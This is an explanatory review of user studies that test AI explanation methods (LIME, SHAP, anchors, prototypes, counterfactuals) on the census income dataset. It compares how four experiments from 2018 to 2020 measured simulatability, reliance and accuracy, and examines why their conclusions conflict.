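# Why user studies of the same AI explanation methods reach different conclusions

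## How are explanations of AI models tested on people?

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to make a model's outputs understandable to the people who build the model, use it or are affected by its decisions. Many models combine their inputs in so many ways that even their developers cannot trace why one applicant gets a loan and another does not. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an account of why a model gave a particular output. To test whether these explanations help people, researchers run user studies. They show explanations to participants and measure how the participants differ from people who saw none, or from themselves at an earlier stage.

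Experiments from 2018 to 2020 tested several of the same methods, in some cases on the same dataset, and reached opposite conclusions about which methods work. To understand the disagreement, a reader needs to know what each method shows a person and what the experimenter then asks. Both are easiest to see in a single example.

The case comes from the Adult dataset, an extract of the 1994 United States census in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine learning repository. For each of 48,842 people, the dataset lists 14 attributes, such as age, education and occupation, and whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model learns to predict from the attributes whether a person earned more than that. The task suits experiments because the true answers are known, ordinary people have some idea of who earns how much, and models do well without being perfect. Zhang, Liao and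 Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, trained a model that was right 84% of the time. In a pilot for *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people without any AI help were right about 70% of the time. Researchers still use the task. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) used it in a user study, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses ACSIncome, a newer income dataset of the same kind.

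### One record, four kinds of explanation

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) includes the record of a married white American man between 29 and 37. He finished high school, has a blue-collar job in the private sector, works 40 hours a week or fewer, and has no capital gains and low capital losses. The paper's model gives a 0.57 probability that he earns more than $50,000, so it predicts "over".

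A feature attribution gives each input feature a signed weight for its contribution to that output. It usually appears as a bar chart with one bar per attribute. For this man, a long bar for "married" might point towards "over $50,000", and shorter bars for "high school" and "blue-collar" might point the other way. LIME and SHAP both produce charts like this but calculate the weights differently.

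*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. It chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f in the neighbourhood π of the record, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of g become the bars. They describe how the model treats records similar to this man's and may be very inaccurate for a woman of sixty.

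SHAP starts from the model's average output, the base value. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the computation, it reveals the person's attributes one at a time, notes how far each one moves the expected output, and averages these movements over all possible orderings. The order matters because attributes overlap. The man is "married" and also a "husband", and whichever of the two comes first will take most of the credit; averaging divides it between them. The contributions then add up exactly:

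model output = base value + sum of all feature contributions

In an invented example, a base value of 0.25 plus 0.36 for being a married husband, 0.05 for age and 0.04 for sex, minus 0.06 for education and 0.07 for occupation, gives 0.57. An exact calculation uses every subset of the features. The twelve attributes in this record have 4,096 subsets, so software often estimates the values by sampling or regression.

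An anchor is an if-then rule that, when it applies, almost always fixes the model's output. The anchor for this man uses nine of his twelve attributes. If a person is from the United States, has low capital losses, is white, male, married, a husband, a high-school graduate, a blue-collar worker and between 29 and 37, then the model predicts "over". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the rule is this long because he is so close to the model's dividing line that almost any change to him flips the prediction. Easier cases get shorter rules. One of their anchors for the same dataset is, in effect, that if a person has never married and has no capital gain or loss, then the model predicts at most $50,000. The algorithm builds a rule by starting with no conditions and adding them. It samples records that satisfy each candidate rule and checks how often the model's output stays the same. A candidate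 qualifies once the samples give enough confidence that this share is at least 95%, and the algorithm keeps the qualifying rule that applies to the most records.

A prototype explanation shows a similar known case. For our man, that might be another married manual worker in his thirties whom the census lists as earning over $50,000. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes one way to do this, which is to choose a small set of representative records and display the nearest one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead built the comparison into the model. Their neural network stores 20 prototypes for each class and predicts the class of the one closest to the record in the network's internal space. The participant sees that prototype and scores for the features that mattered most to the match. The prototype method therefore explained its own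 model, which was 81.9% accurate on the census data, while LIME and anchors explained a different model, which was 83.5% accurate.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the output, for example "had this man never married, the model would have predicted at most $50,000". *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes a basic method from earlier work, which searches for an altered record c that minimises yloss(f(c), y) + |x − c|. The first term is small when the model gives c the desired answer y, and the second is small when c is close to the original record x. The paper's own method adds a term that rewards variety, so that a person gets several different ways to reach the other outcome. A counterfactual is always true of the model, because it comes from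 running the model on the altered record, but it can still be useless as advice. A search that doesn't account for how the features depend on one another may propose that someone obtain a higher degree and become younger. Hase and Bansal tested a similar method, the decision-boundary explanation, which shows the participant the edits, one at a time, that lead from the original record to a similar one with the opposite prediction.

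### What an experimenter can ask

Suppose the model predicts that the man earned over $50,000, but he actually earned $35,000. An experimenter can ask a participant what the model will predict, what the man earned, whether to accept the model's prediction, or how good the explanation is. The answer "over $50,000" is right for the first question but wrong for the second.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of it. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new inputs. For example, they study explanations for some census records, then predict the model's output for others. In counterfactual simulation, people predict how the model would respond if an input they have already seen were changed.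 They might see the blue-collar man, his prediction and its explanation, then say what the model would predict if he worked 50 hours a week. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, people named the change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal turned this into a prediction task because it is easier to run with many people. Despite its name, counterfactual simulation can test any explanation method, including LIME and anchors, not just counterfactual explanations.

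Some experimenters let participants say "I don't know". They then report two numbers: human precision, which is the share of correct predictions among those the person chose to make, and coverage, the share of items the person chose to answer. One participant who answers four records out of ten and gets all four right has a human precision of 100% and a coverage of 40%. Another who answers all ten and gets eight right has 80% and 100%. The second has made twice as many correct predictions and has the lower precision. (Anchors have a precision and a coverage of their own, which describe how reliable the rule is and how many records it fits, and involve no participant.)

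Assisted accuracy is the share of people's final decisions that match the truth when they have the AI's help. The natural comparisons are the accuracy of the people alone and of the AI alone. A person can score well without understanding the model by copying the answers of a good one.

Reliance is the extent to which people go along with the model. Zhang and colleagues had participants commit to an answer, showed them the AI's prediction, and let them choose between the two. They counted how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. People may switch out of good judgement or deference, and a raw count of switches doesn't separate the two. Researchers therefore speak of appropriate reliance, which takes two rates to describe: how often people follow the AI when it is right, and how often they override it when it is wrong.

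| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | predictions that match the model's output ÷ all items |
| Human precision | predictions that match the model's output ÷ items the person chose to answer |
| Coverage | items the person chose to answer ÷ all items |
| Assisted accuracy | final decisions that match the truth ÷ all final decisions |
| Appropriate reliance when the AI is right | final decisions that follow the AI ÷ cases in which the AI is right |
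| Appropriate reliance when the AI is wrong | final decisions that override the AI ÷ cases in which the AI is wrong |

On a yes-or-no question like the census task, the last three rows hang together. A final decision is correct if the person follows a correct AI or overrides a wrong one, so

assisted accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × rate of following it there) + (share where it is wrong × rate of overriding it there)

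If an AI is right in 75% of cases, someone who always follows it has an assisted accuracy of 75%. Someone who follows it in 90% of the cases where it is right and overrides it in 30% of the cases where it is wrong has the same assisted accuracy (67.5% + 7.5% = 75%), even though they can to some extent tell good predictions from bad ones. An explanation that moved people from the first behavior to the second would look worthless in a study of assisted accuracy and useful in a study of reliance.

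The remaining question, how good the explanation is, has no correct answer, so researchers ask people for ratings. Hase and Bansal asked people to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a forced choice instead, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one.

Reading an explanation also imposes cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. To apply a LIME chart to a new person, a reader has to work out which weights still hold and add them up with their signs. To apply an anchor, the reader checks whether every condition is met, which is quick for two conditions and slower for nine. Researchers have scales for measuring this effort but seldom use them in this field. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted 85 papers with user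 studies by what they measured, and only 5 appear under workload. Trust was measured in 28, while 20 tested understanding objectively, 17 asked people how well they felt they understood, and 9 measured how well human and AI performed as a team (a paper can appear in more than one group). Because the measures vary so much, two studies of the same method often have no measure in common.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

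Studies also differ in how closely they resemble actual use of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels, whose names later researchers have largely kept.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, and the researcher checks whether the explanations help them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. This level gives the strongest evidence that a method works in its intended setting, but it is also the most expensive because experts' time is scarce.

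Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a simplified task. Lay participants are cheaper and more numerous than radiologists or loan officers, and researchers can control the task's difficulty and time limit. The census experiments are of this kind. Their participants were students or online workers who were not recruited for experience in estimating incomes, and their answers had no consequences outside the experiment.

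Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher chooses a formal property that a good explanation ought to have and computes it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) scored LIME and SHAP this way on the census data, and even without participants, the ranking depended on the property. LIME did better on fidelity, which measures how closely the simple stand-in model reproduces the real model's outputs. SHAP did better on faithfulness, which measures whether the features with large weights are the ones that change the output. A program can also take the participant's place. In a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, a program that applied anchors to unseen census records predicted the model's output correctly about 96% of the time where the rules applied. A program that applied LIME weights to every record was correct about 80% of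 the time. But the 80% figure depends on an assumption about how a person would use LIME, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how real users would.

Most projects that evaluate explanations are functionally grounded, meaning they use computed scores instead of human subjects. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth involve people. Each step away from the real task saves money but adds an assumption. Relying on a computed score assumes that it tracks what lay people can do, and testing lay people on census records assumes that their performance tracks what a loan officer can do with applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both relationships as open problems in 2017. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues wrote in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) that the field still had no standard way to define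 or evaluate explainability.

### What it means for studies to disagree

Two explanation methods can give different accounts of the same prediction. Because LIME caps the number of bars in its chart, it might give "married" a large weight and leave out "husband", while SHAP splits the credit between the two. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce Shapley values, so such differences are to be expected. Researchers can find these differences without participants by running both methods on the same record and comparing the charts.

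Studies disagree when one team finds that an explanation method helps people and another finds that the same method doesn't help, or helps less than a rival method that did worse elsewhere. This could happen even if LIME and SHAP agreed on every weight for every person in the census. Two results contradict each other only if the studies used the same method, the same measure and similar participants, and few pairs of studies meet all of those conditions. If LIME raises simulation accuracy in one experiment and SHAP leaves assisted accuracy unchanged in another, both results can be true, because the teams tested different methods and measured different things.

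## Which experiments on the same data reached opposite conclusions?

Between 2018 and 2020, four research teams used the census income data to test explanation methods on people. Two asked participants to predict the model's output, and disagreed about whether anchors or LIME helped more. The other two asked participants what the people in the records really earned, and neither found that SHAP charts made the answers more accurate.

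### Predicting the model with anchors or LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to fix what they saw as a weakness in LIME, their own earlier method. Readers can't tell from a LIME chart which other records it applies to. With an anchor, they can check whether a record meets its conditions, so the team expected people to predict the model's output more reliably with anchors than with LIME. They tested this on 26 students.

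All 26 students had taken or were taking a machine learning course, so the researchers could assume they knew terms such as "model" and "prediction". Each student first browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten other census records. The student then saw one explanation and predicted the output for ten records, and did the same after seeing a second explanation. The explanations were similar in length, with at most five bars in a LIME chart and one to five conditions in an anchor.

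Each student then repeated the procedure on a second dataset, which records whether released prisoners were rearrested, using whichever method, anchors or LIME, they had not used on the census data. The census comparison is therefore between different groups of students, and a few unusually quick students in one group could have shifted the result.

The researchers told students to predict only when they were very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know", so the results measure the precision of the students' predictions. On the census records, precision was 54.8% before any explanation, barely better than guessing. After one explanation, it was 68.3% with LIME and 100% with anchors, although the students with anchors also answered "I don't know" more often.

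On the census data, anchors had a large advantage in precision after one explanation, which is the result that later writers remember. After the second explanation, LIME had the higher precision, at 89.9% compared with 87.4% for anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that anchors give higher precision, but they based this on the whole study, which also included the prisoner data and a system that answers questions about images.

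Hase and Bansal measured the same ability under stricter conditions. They made participants answer every item, included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, and compared the same examples with and without explanations. But for the census data, they generated LIME charts and anchors with Ribeiro and colleagues' released code, prepared the data in the same way, and trained a neural network of the same design. Software differences are therefore unlikely to explain why the two teams disagreed.

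Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates and required each to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. They trained the students, tested them in person, paid them $15 an hour, and used a screening test to check that each one understood the explanation method and the procedure. They randomly assigned each student to one of ten conditions, which paired one of five explanation methods with either the census records or a collection of one-sentence film reviews. The methods were LIME, anchors, prototypes, decision-boundary explanations, and a composite that showed the other four together. Ten students returned for a second test with a different method and dataset, and the study produced 39 usable tests in total.

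In the forward simulation test, a student studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions but no explanations. The student then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new records, without looking back at the examples. Next, the student studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new records again. Because only the explanations had changed, Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to them.

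The counterfactual simulation test also had two rounds. In the first round, the student saw a census record, the person's true income, the model's prediction, and a copy of the record with one to three attributes changed. The student then predicted the model's output for the changed copy. In the second round, the student answered the same items with an explanation of the original prediction.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly for 70.7% of the census items on average. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain on the census data. Decision-boundary explanations added 5.27 points, anchors 5.01 and prototypes 1.68. The composite explanation added only 0.33, even though it included the LIME chart. On the film reviews, no method made a clear difference.

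These census figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal also report each type of test separately, but with the census records and film reviews combined. On forward simulation across both datasets, LIME added 5.70 points and anchors 0.86, and neither gain was statistically significant. On counterfactual simulation, prototypes did best, with a significant gain of 9.53 points. Hase and Bansal don't give a separate figure for anchors on forward simulation with census records, the test closest to the one Ribeiro and colleagues ran.

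Hase and Bansal warn that their uncertainty ranges are wide. The evidence that LIME helped on the census data is stronger than the evidence that it helped more than anchors did.

### Judging the truth with SHAP

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked participants what people really earned, not what the model would predict. One of the three worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, and they had in mind the task of checking alerts. For example, when a model flags a payment as possible fraud, an employee already knows the prediction and has to decide whether it is right.

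They cite an earlier experiment, published in 2014, in which SHAP-style explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a model's behavior. They did not think this meant SHAP would help someone check alerts, but they saw two ways it might. If the chart gave a large weight to something that made no sense, the person would have a reason to doubt the alert. The chart might also draw attention to a detail the person would otherwise have missed.

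In their first experiment, they trained a model on five attributes from the census data and treated each prediction of "over $50,000" as an alert. The participants were 102 undergraduates in an introductory machine learning course. For each record, students saw the five attributes, the model's confidence that the person earned more than $50,000, and its average confidence over all records. They then judged whether the person actually earned that much. In the main accuracy test, each student judged ten records without a SHAP chart and then the same ten with one.

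Students were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but that can simply mean a study was too small to detect an effect. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which is used to rule out differences larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of five percentage points, they ruled out a larger difference in either direction. This makes their null result more informative than most, but it still allows for a gain of two or three points, which might matter to a bank with thousands of alerts to check.

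The comparison was also demanding for SHAP because students saw the confidence score in both conditions, so the experiment measured only what the chart added to that score. Afterwards, the students discussed their decisions in small groups and wrote reports. The evidence they mentioned most often was the person's attributes, followed by the confidence score. They used the charts mainly to adjust their reading of the score. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the model's confidence that a person was well paid. They thought this was backwards, so they treated the low score as less of a warning. The charts rarely changed a student's initial belief. Weerts and colleagues caution that these accounts, written in hindsight, may not match what the students did at the time.

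The design of the first experiment may also have worked against SHAP because students always judged a record without the chart first, and some may have been reluctant to change their answer. A second experiment avoided this problem by having participants judge each pupil only once. One group had charts for one set of pupils but not for another, and the second group had the reverse. The experiment used a different dataset, the mathematics results of pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, with 13 attributes instead of five. The 57 participants were mainly graduate and doctoral students in computer science or data science who already knew the basics of SHAP.

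In their second experiment, Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy. This time they did not report an equivalence test, and their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence against SHAP than the first.

Participants did read the charts, which changed what they thought about without making them measurably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They explained each answer as they gave it, and for five of the fourteen pupils that Weerts and colleagues compared, the chart seemed to affect the reasons. In one case, 11 of the 29 explanations from people with the chart mentioned the pupil's absences, which the chart had given a large weight, compared with 2 of 20 from people without it.

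Zhang and colleagues studied whether information about a single prediction could improve trust calibration among people with no particular technical background. Trust calibration means that people rely on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. The researchers tested two kinds of information, a confidence score and a SHAP chart.

The confidence experiment had 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each received $3, plus five cents for every correct final answer and minus two cents for every wrong one. Each record showed eight attributes and, for each one, how many out of ten people with that value earned more than $50,000. The number for executives and managers was five. The researchers added these numbers, along with 20 practice records with feedback, to give participants some of the knowledge an expert would have.

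The main test had 40 records. Zhang and colleagues varied whether participants saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people, whether they saw the model's prediction before deciding to use it, and whether the model had access to marital status. This made eight conditions with nine people in each.

As the researchers had hoped, people who saw confidence scores adopted the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. But the scores did not raise the accuracy of AI-assisted decisions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the records on which the AI was unsure were also hard for them, so rejecting its answer on those records gained them little.

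For the SHAP experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine more people and replaced the confidence score with a chart. They reasoned that a chart with no strong bars might alert people to a weak prediction. They compared these nine with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen confidence scores and one that had seen only the AI's prediction.

The people with SHAP charts adopted the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was high as when it was low, much like the people who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy with the AI's help was, if anything, slightly lower than that group's. With nine people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But it did detect the effect of confidence scores on reliance in groups of the same size, so SHAP charts probably affect reliance less than confidence scores do in this task.

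### Which of the results contradict each other

| Experiment | Participants | What they did | What the researchers compared | Main result on the census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018 | 26 students with machine learning coursework | Predicted the model, with "I don't know" allowed | Anchors and LIME | Human precision after one explanation: 100% with anchors, 68.3% with LIME |
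| Weerts and colleagues, 2019, first experiment | 102 undergraduates in a machine learning course | Judged whether the person really earned over $50,000 | A confidence score with and without a SHAP chart | Accuracy: 61% with SHAP, 59% without, equivalent within five points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 72 crowd workers, then nine more for SHAP | Judged the person's income with the AI's help | Confidence scores, SHAP charts and neither | Confidence scores improved trust calibration and SHAP charts did not; neither raised assisted accuracy |
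| Hase and Bansal, 2020 | 32 undergraduates with computer science or statistics coursework, spread over ten conditions | Predicted the model, with an answer required | Accuracy before and after explanations | LIME added 11.25 points, anchors 5.01 |

The first and last rows conflict most clearly. Both teams tested anchors and LIME by asking students with some technical training to predict the model's output. Anchors did far better after one explanation in the first experiment, but LIME did better in the last.

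The two experiments' results conflict more on anchors than on LIME. In the 2018 experiment, students' precision with LIME rose from 54.8% before any explanation to 68.3% after one and 89.9% after two. Some of that rise may have come from practice, but it is consistent with Hase and Bansal's 2020 finding that LIME helps people predict the output of a model of the census data. With anchors, students in the 2018 experiment made no mistakes after one explanation, while those in the 2020 experiment showed no clear improvement.

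The two SHAP experiments reached the same conclusion about accuracy, although one tested machine learning students and the other tested crowd workers. Neither contradicts Hase and Bansal's finding about LIME, because both tested a different method and scored people's answers against true incomes.

The four teams also gave people noticeably different tasks and records, although their data came from the same source. Participants saw five attributes in the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues and eight in the one by Zhang and colleagues, while the example record that Ribeiro and colleagues print has twelve. Ribeiro and colleagues drew their test records at random, whereas Weerts and colleagues used only people whom the model had placed above $50,000. Zhang and colleagues took equal numbers of records from five bands of confidence, which lowered their AI's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test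 data to 75% on the records that participants saw. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, the model was wrong on half of the records.

Later experiments with the income task tested other kinds of explanation. In 2022, Le and colleagues showed people how the model's confidence would change if an attribute changed, such as from married to divorced. Dorsch and Moll (2024) report in their review, *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, that this raised accuracy and people's willingness to adopt the AI's answer. So explanations can improve decisions on this task, even though SHAP charts did not.

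In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao, Vaughan and colleagues had people think aloud as they used either feature charts or similar cases. Dorsch and Moll report that people showed anchoring bias with the charts, giving too much weight to the first information they received, but checked the prediction more carefully with similar cases. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley reran the study's income task with language models in place of people.

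### Dorsch and Moll's explanation of the conflict

Dorsch and Moll reviewed these experiments to work out what kind of explanation a decision-maker can use. They argue that a good explanation resembles the reasons people give one another. By that standard, if-then rules should do well because people reason with them every day. A chart of weights should do badly. To judge the model's confidence from a SHAP chart, a reader has to add the positive and negative bars and see how far the total is from zero, which few people without technical training would think to do.

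Hase and Bansal's result is awkward for this view, because LIME charts did better than if-then rules. Dorsch and Moll offer three reasons why feature charts might have succeeded there after failing elsewhere:

1. **Technical training.** Hase and Bansal's students had taken computer science or statistics, and so were better equipped to read the charts than participants with no technical background.
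2. **Simulatability and accuracy.** Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted the model. Dorsch and Moll suggest that a person who reads charts fluently might find this easier than using them to work out the truth.
3. **Cognitive load.** Working out what a chart means for a decision takes mental effort, and how much it takes depends partly on education. Hase and Bansal's students may have found the effort manageable where others struggled.

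The first and third reasons are closely linked, since training is supposed to help by making the charts less tiring to use. Dorsch and Moll arrived at all three by comparing published experiments. None of the four teams varied training while keeping the task the same, and none tested the same people on both predicting the model's output and judging the truth.

Dorsch and Moll acknowledge in a footnote that Weerts and colleagues also tested students with technical training but found no benefit from the charts. They attribute this to poorly calibrated confidence scores, which those students saw both with and without a chart. They don't mention that the students in the 2018 anchors experiment had also studied machine learning.

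They treat the disagreement over anchors separately and give two further reasons for it. The first is that half of Hase and Bansal's testing was counterfactual, and anchors are poorly suited to that. Take the earlier rule about people who have never married and have no capital gain or loss. If such a person marries, the rule no longer applies and doesn't determine what the model will predict, so it would be a logical mistake to conclude that the prediction must change.

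Dorsch and Moll recognise that this cannot explain why anchors also did little for forward simulation, and suggest that presentation made the difference there. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled the "if" and "then" parts of each rule, while Hase and Bansal used a more technical format without those labels. Neither team compared the two formats, so this remains a guess. Dorsch and Moll say they can point to no other difference, but Hase and Bansal name two in their paper. Their participants had to answer every item and could not score well by guessing the true income.

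Dorsch and Moll also misdescribe the anchors experiment when they introduce it as a study of participant accuracy, in which anchors beat LIME at helping people get the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues scored students on how well they predicted the model's output, not on whether they knew what people in the census earned. Dorsch and Moll later correctly call the experiment a "test of simulatability". The difference between predicting a model and judging the truth may therefore help explain why LIME succeeded where SHAP did not, but it cannot explain why the two teams disagreed about anchors, because both measured how well people predicted the model.

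## Do differences in participants' training explain the conflict?

Dorsch and Moll's first explanation for the conflict is that some participants had technical training and others did not. In these experiments, "training" can mean three things. The first is a machine-learning background, meaning prior study or practice of machine learning, statistics or computer science. The second is domain knowledge, which on the census task means knowing who tends to earn what. The third is instruction the researchers give during the study, such as a tutorial on reading the charts or practice trials with feedback. Participants can have one kind of training without another. A loan officer, for example, may know a lot about incomes but have never seen a SHAP chart.

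Dorsch and Moll use "training" in more than one sense. They point out that the crowd workers who saw SHAP charts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had learned during the study how to read the charts, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to be the whole problem. They also contrast Hase and Bansal's students with participants elsewhere "who had no technical training". Both statements can be true, because the crowd workers had been taught to read the charts but had no technical background. The difference matters in practice because an afternoon tutorial is something an employer can offer staff who don't have a technical degree.

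They also describe the typical user of a decision-support system as someone who knows the domain but knows little or nothing about machine learning. The census samples, mostly students with technical coursework, are nearly the opposite. The samples differ from one another in machine-learning background but hardly at all in domain knowledge.

### The four census samples

Sorting the experiments by background and by task shows which comparisons are possible.

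| | Predicted the model's output | Judged what the person earned |
|---|---|---|
| Technical coursework | Ribeiro and colleagues: anchors far ahead of LIME after one explanation. Hase and Bansal: LIME helped, anchors showed no clear gain | Weerts and colleagues: no measurable gain from SHAP charts |
| No technical background required | No experiment | Zhang and colleagues: no measurable gain from SHAP charts |

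If training made feature charts useful, the machine learning students should have gained more from SHAP than the crowd workers did, but neither group gained measurably.

Weerts et al. and Hase and Bansal both tested students with technical coursework, but gave them different tasks and got different results. The census results vary more with the task than with participants' background, although the difference between LIME and SHAP may also have contributed.

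Differences in the type of coursework don't support the training explanation either. Feature charts helped Hase and Bansal's students, who needed only one course in computer science or statistics to take part, but did not measurably help the better-prepared students in Weerts and colleagues' study.

In a footnote, Dorsch and Moll attribute the result of Weerts and colleagues to poor calibration. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right in about 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident. Dorsch and Moll also write in the footnote that the confidence score did not improve accuracy compared with the charts.

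Weerts and colleagues did not make that comparison, because every student had the score throughout. They also did not report measuring how well their model's scores were calibrated. Citing other researchers, they warn in general about relying on raw confidence scores, which are often poorly calibrated. A misleading score would have affected the students equally with and without a chart. If anything, it would have given the chart more opportunity to help, since a strange-looking chart could have prompted students to doubt the score.

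The footnote has some merit, because a SHAP chart gives no independent check on the model's score. Its bars add up to that score, so if the score is wrong, the chart breaks a wrong number into parts. This would explain why the charts failed, but it is true for every reader, whatever their training, so it doesn't show that training matters.

Dorsch and Moll could have given a better reply. They argue that novices struggle with feature charts because they can't work out the model's confidence from the bars. The students in the experiment by Weerts and colleagues didn't need that skill, because the confidence score was on the screen. The nine people who saw SHAP charts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues needed it because they had no score to read. Training might therefore help people who have only a chart. But Dorsch and Moll would then have to admit that even a trained reader may gain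 little from a chart when the score is printed beside it.

Differences in training explain even less of the disagreement over anchors. Both samples had some technical training, and a machine learning course would probably not help much with the simple task of checking a record against a rule.

The training explanation remains possible mainly because one cell in the table is empty. Perhaps people need technical training to predict a model's output from a feature chart, but no amount of training helps them judge incomes better with one. All four experiments are consistent with that. Testing it would require asking people without a technical background to predict the census model's output from LIME or SHAP charts, which none of the four teams did.

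### People with and without a machine-learning background

Later researchers have come close to the missing experiment with other models. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) had 231 crowd workers predict the behavior of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each worker saw the car's decision rules in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a text description produced from a template, a modified text with simpler language and indentation, or a program of if-else statements. All four came from the same decision tree, so every worker was trying to understand the same model.

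Each worker watched a one-minute video of the car and then four eight-second clips. After each clip, the worker predicted the car's next moves by choosing from five options and rated their confidence. The worker then repeated the four predictions with the explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay scored each answer as plus one if correct and minus one if wrong, then multiplied it by a confidence weight between 0.2 and 1. A worker's final score was the total with the explanation minus the total before it, so it could range from minus 8 to plus 8.

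People who saw the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people who saw the modified text, and people who saw the program scored about 1.4 points higher than the text group. But these differences depended on experience with computer science. For people with little experience, they shifted in favor of the modified text, by an estimated 2.2 points against the tree and 1.4 against the program. These estimates measure how the differences changed with experience, so they don't show that inexperienced people scored highest with the text.

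Experience changed opinions in the same direction. People rated the text formats as more useful than the program, but the gap was smaller among those with more computer science experience. Some people with little programming experience found the program discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless".

This is the best evidence that background affects how well people predict a model, but only 46 of the 231 workers reported any computer science experience, or about a dozen for each format. The workers also rated their own experience, on a four-point scale. The formats described the car's whole policy, while a LIME chart or an anchor describes one prediction.

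Dorsch and Moll suspect that a technical format made the anchors in Hase and Bansal's experiment less helpful. The complaints about the program make it plausible that such a format can hinder some readers. But in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, the readers who struggled were those without a technical background, and Hase and Bansal's students had one.

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested LIME on 149 people recruited online, most of whom had little experience of AI. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many as they could of 100 comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, they saw the model's label, its confidence, and a chart of the ten words that mattered most to the prediction. They then answered 12 questions about the system, worth up to 15 points, such as what the weights meant and what the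 model might predict from particular words.

Previous experience with AI did not predict people's scores on this test (p = 0.572). Scores fell by an estimated 0.13 points for each step up the experience scale, and the standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of about 0.3. Age predicted scores, which were about two thirds of a point lower for every additional ten years. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users of explanations may be more alike than different, and they doubt that tailoring explanations to individual users is worthwhile.

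Nimmo and colleagues' sample cannot support a similar conclusion about specialists. Participants rated their experience on a scale from 0 to 10, but the highest rating was 6 and nearly everyone was between 1 and 4. Comparing people who know a little with people who know slightly more is weak evidence of what a machine learning course would do. The charts may also have been too easy for background to matter. In the example the paper prints, one insulting word has a weight of 0.829 and no other word has more than 0.03. People can read that chart without knowing statistics, whereas a census chart with several bars of similar length requires some mental arithmetic.

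Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) returned to the census data in *Explain it Like I'm Me* to check these results with better measures. They gave participants ten questions from an established test of machine learning literacy instead of relying only on self-ratings. The 149 participants in the main study judged whether each of eight people in the census earned more than $50,000, first without help and then with the model's prediction and a SHAP chart. The researchers chose records on which the model was unsure, and its predictions were right for four of the eight.

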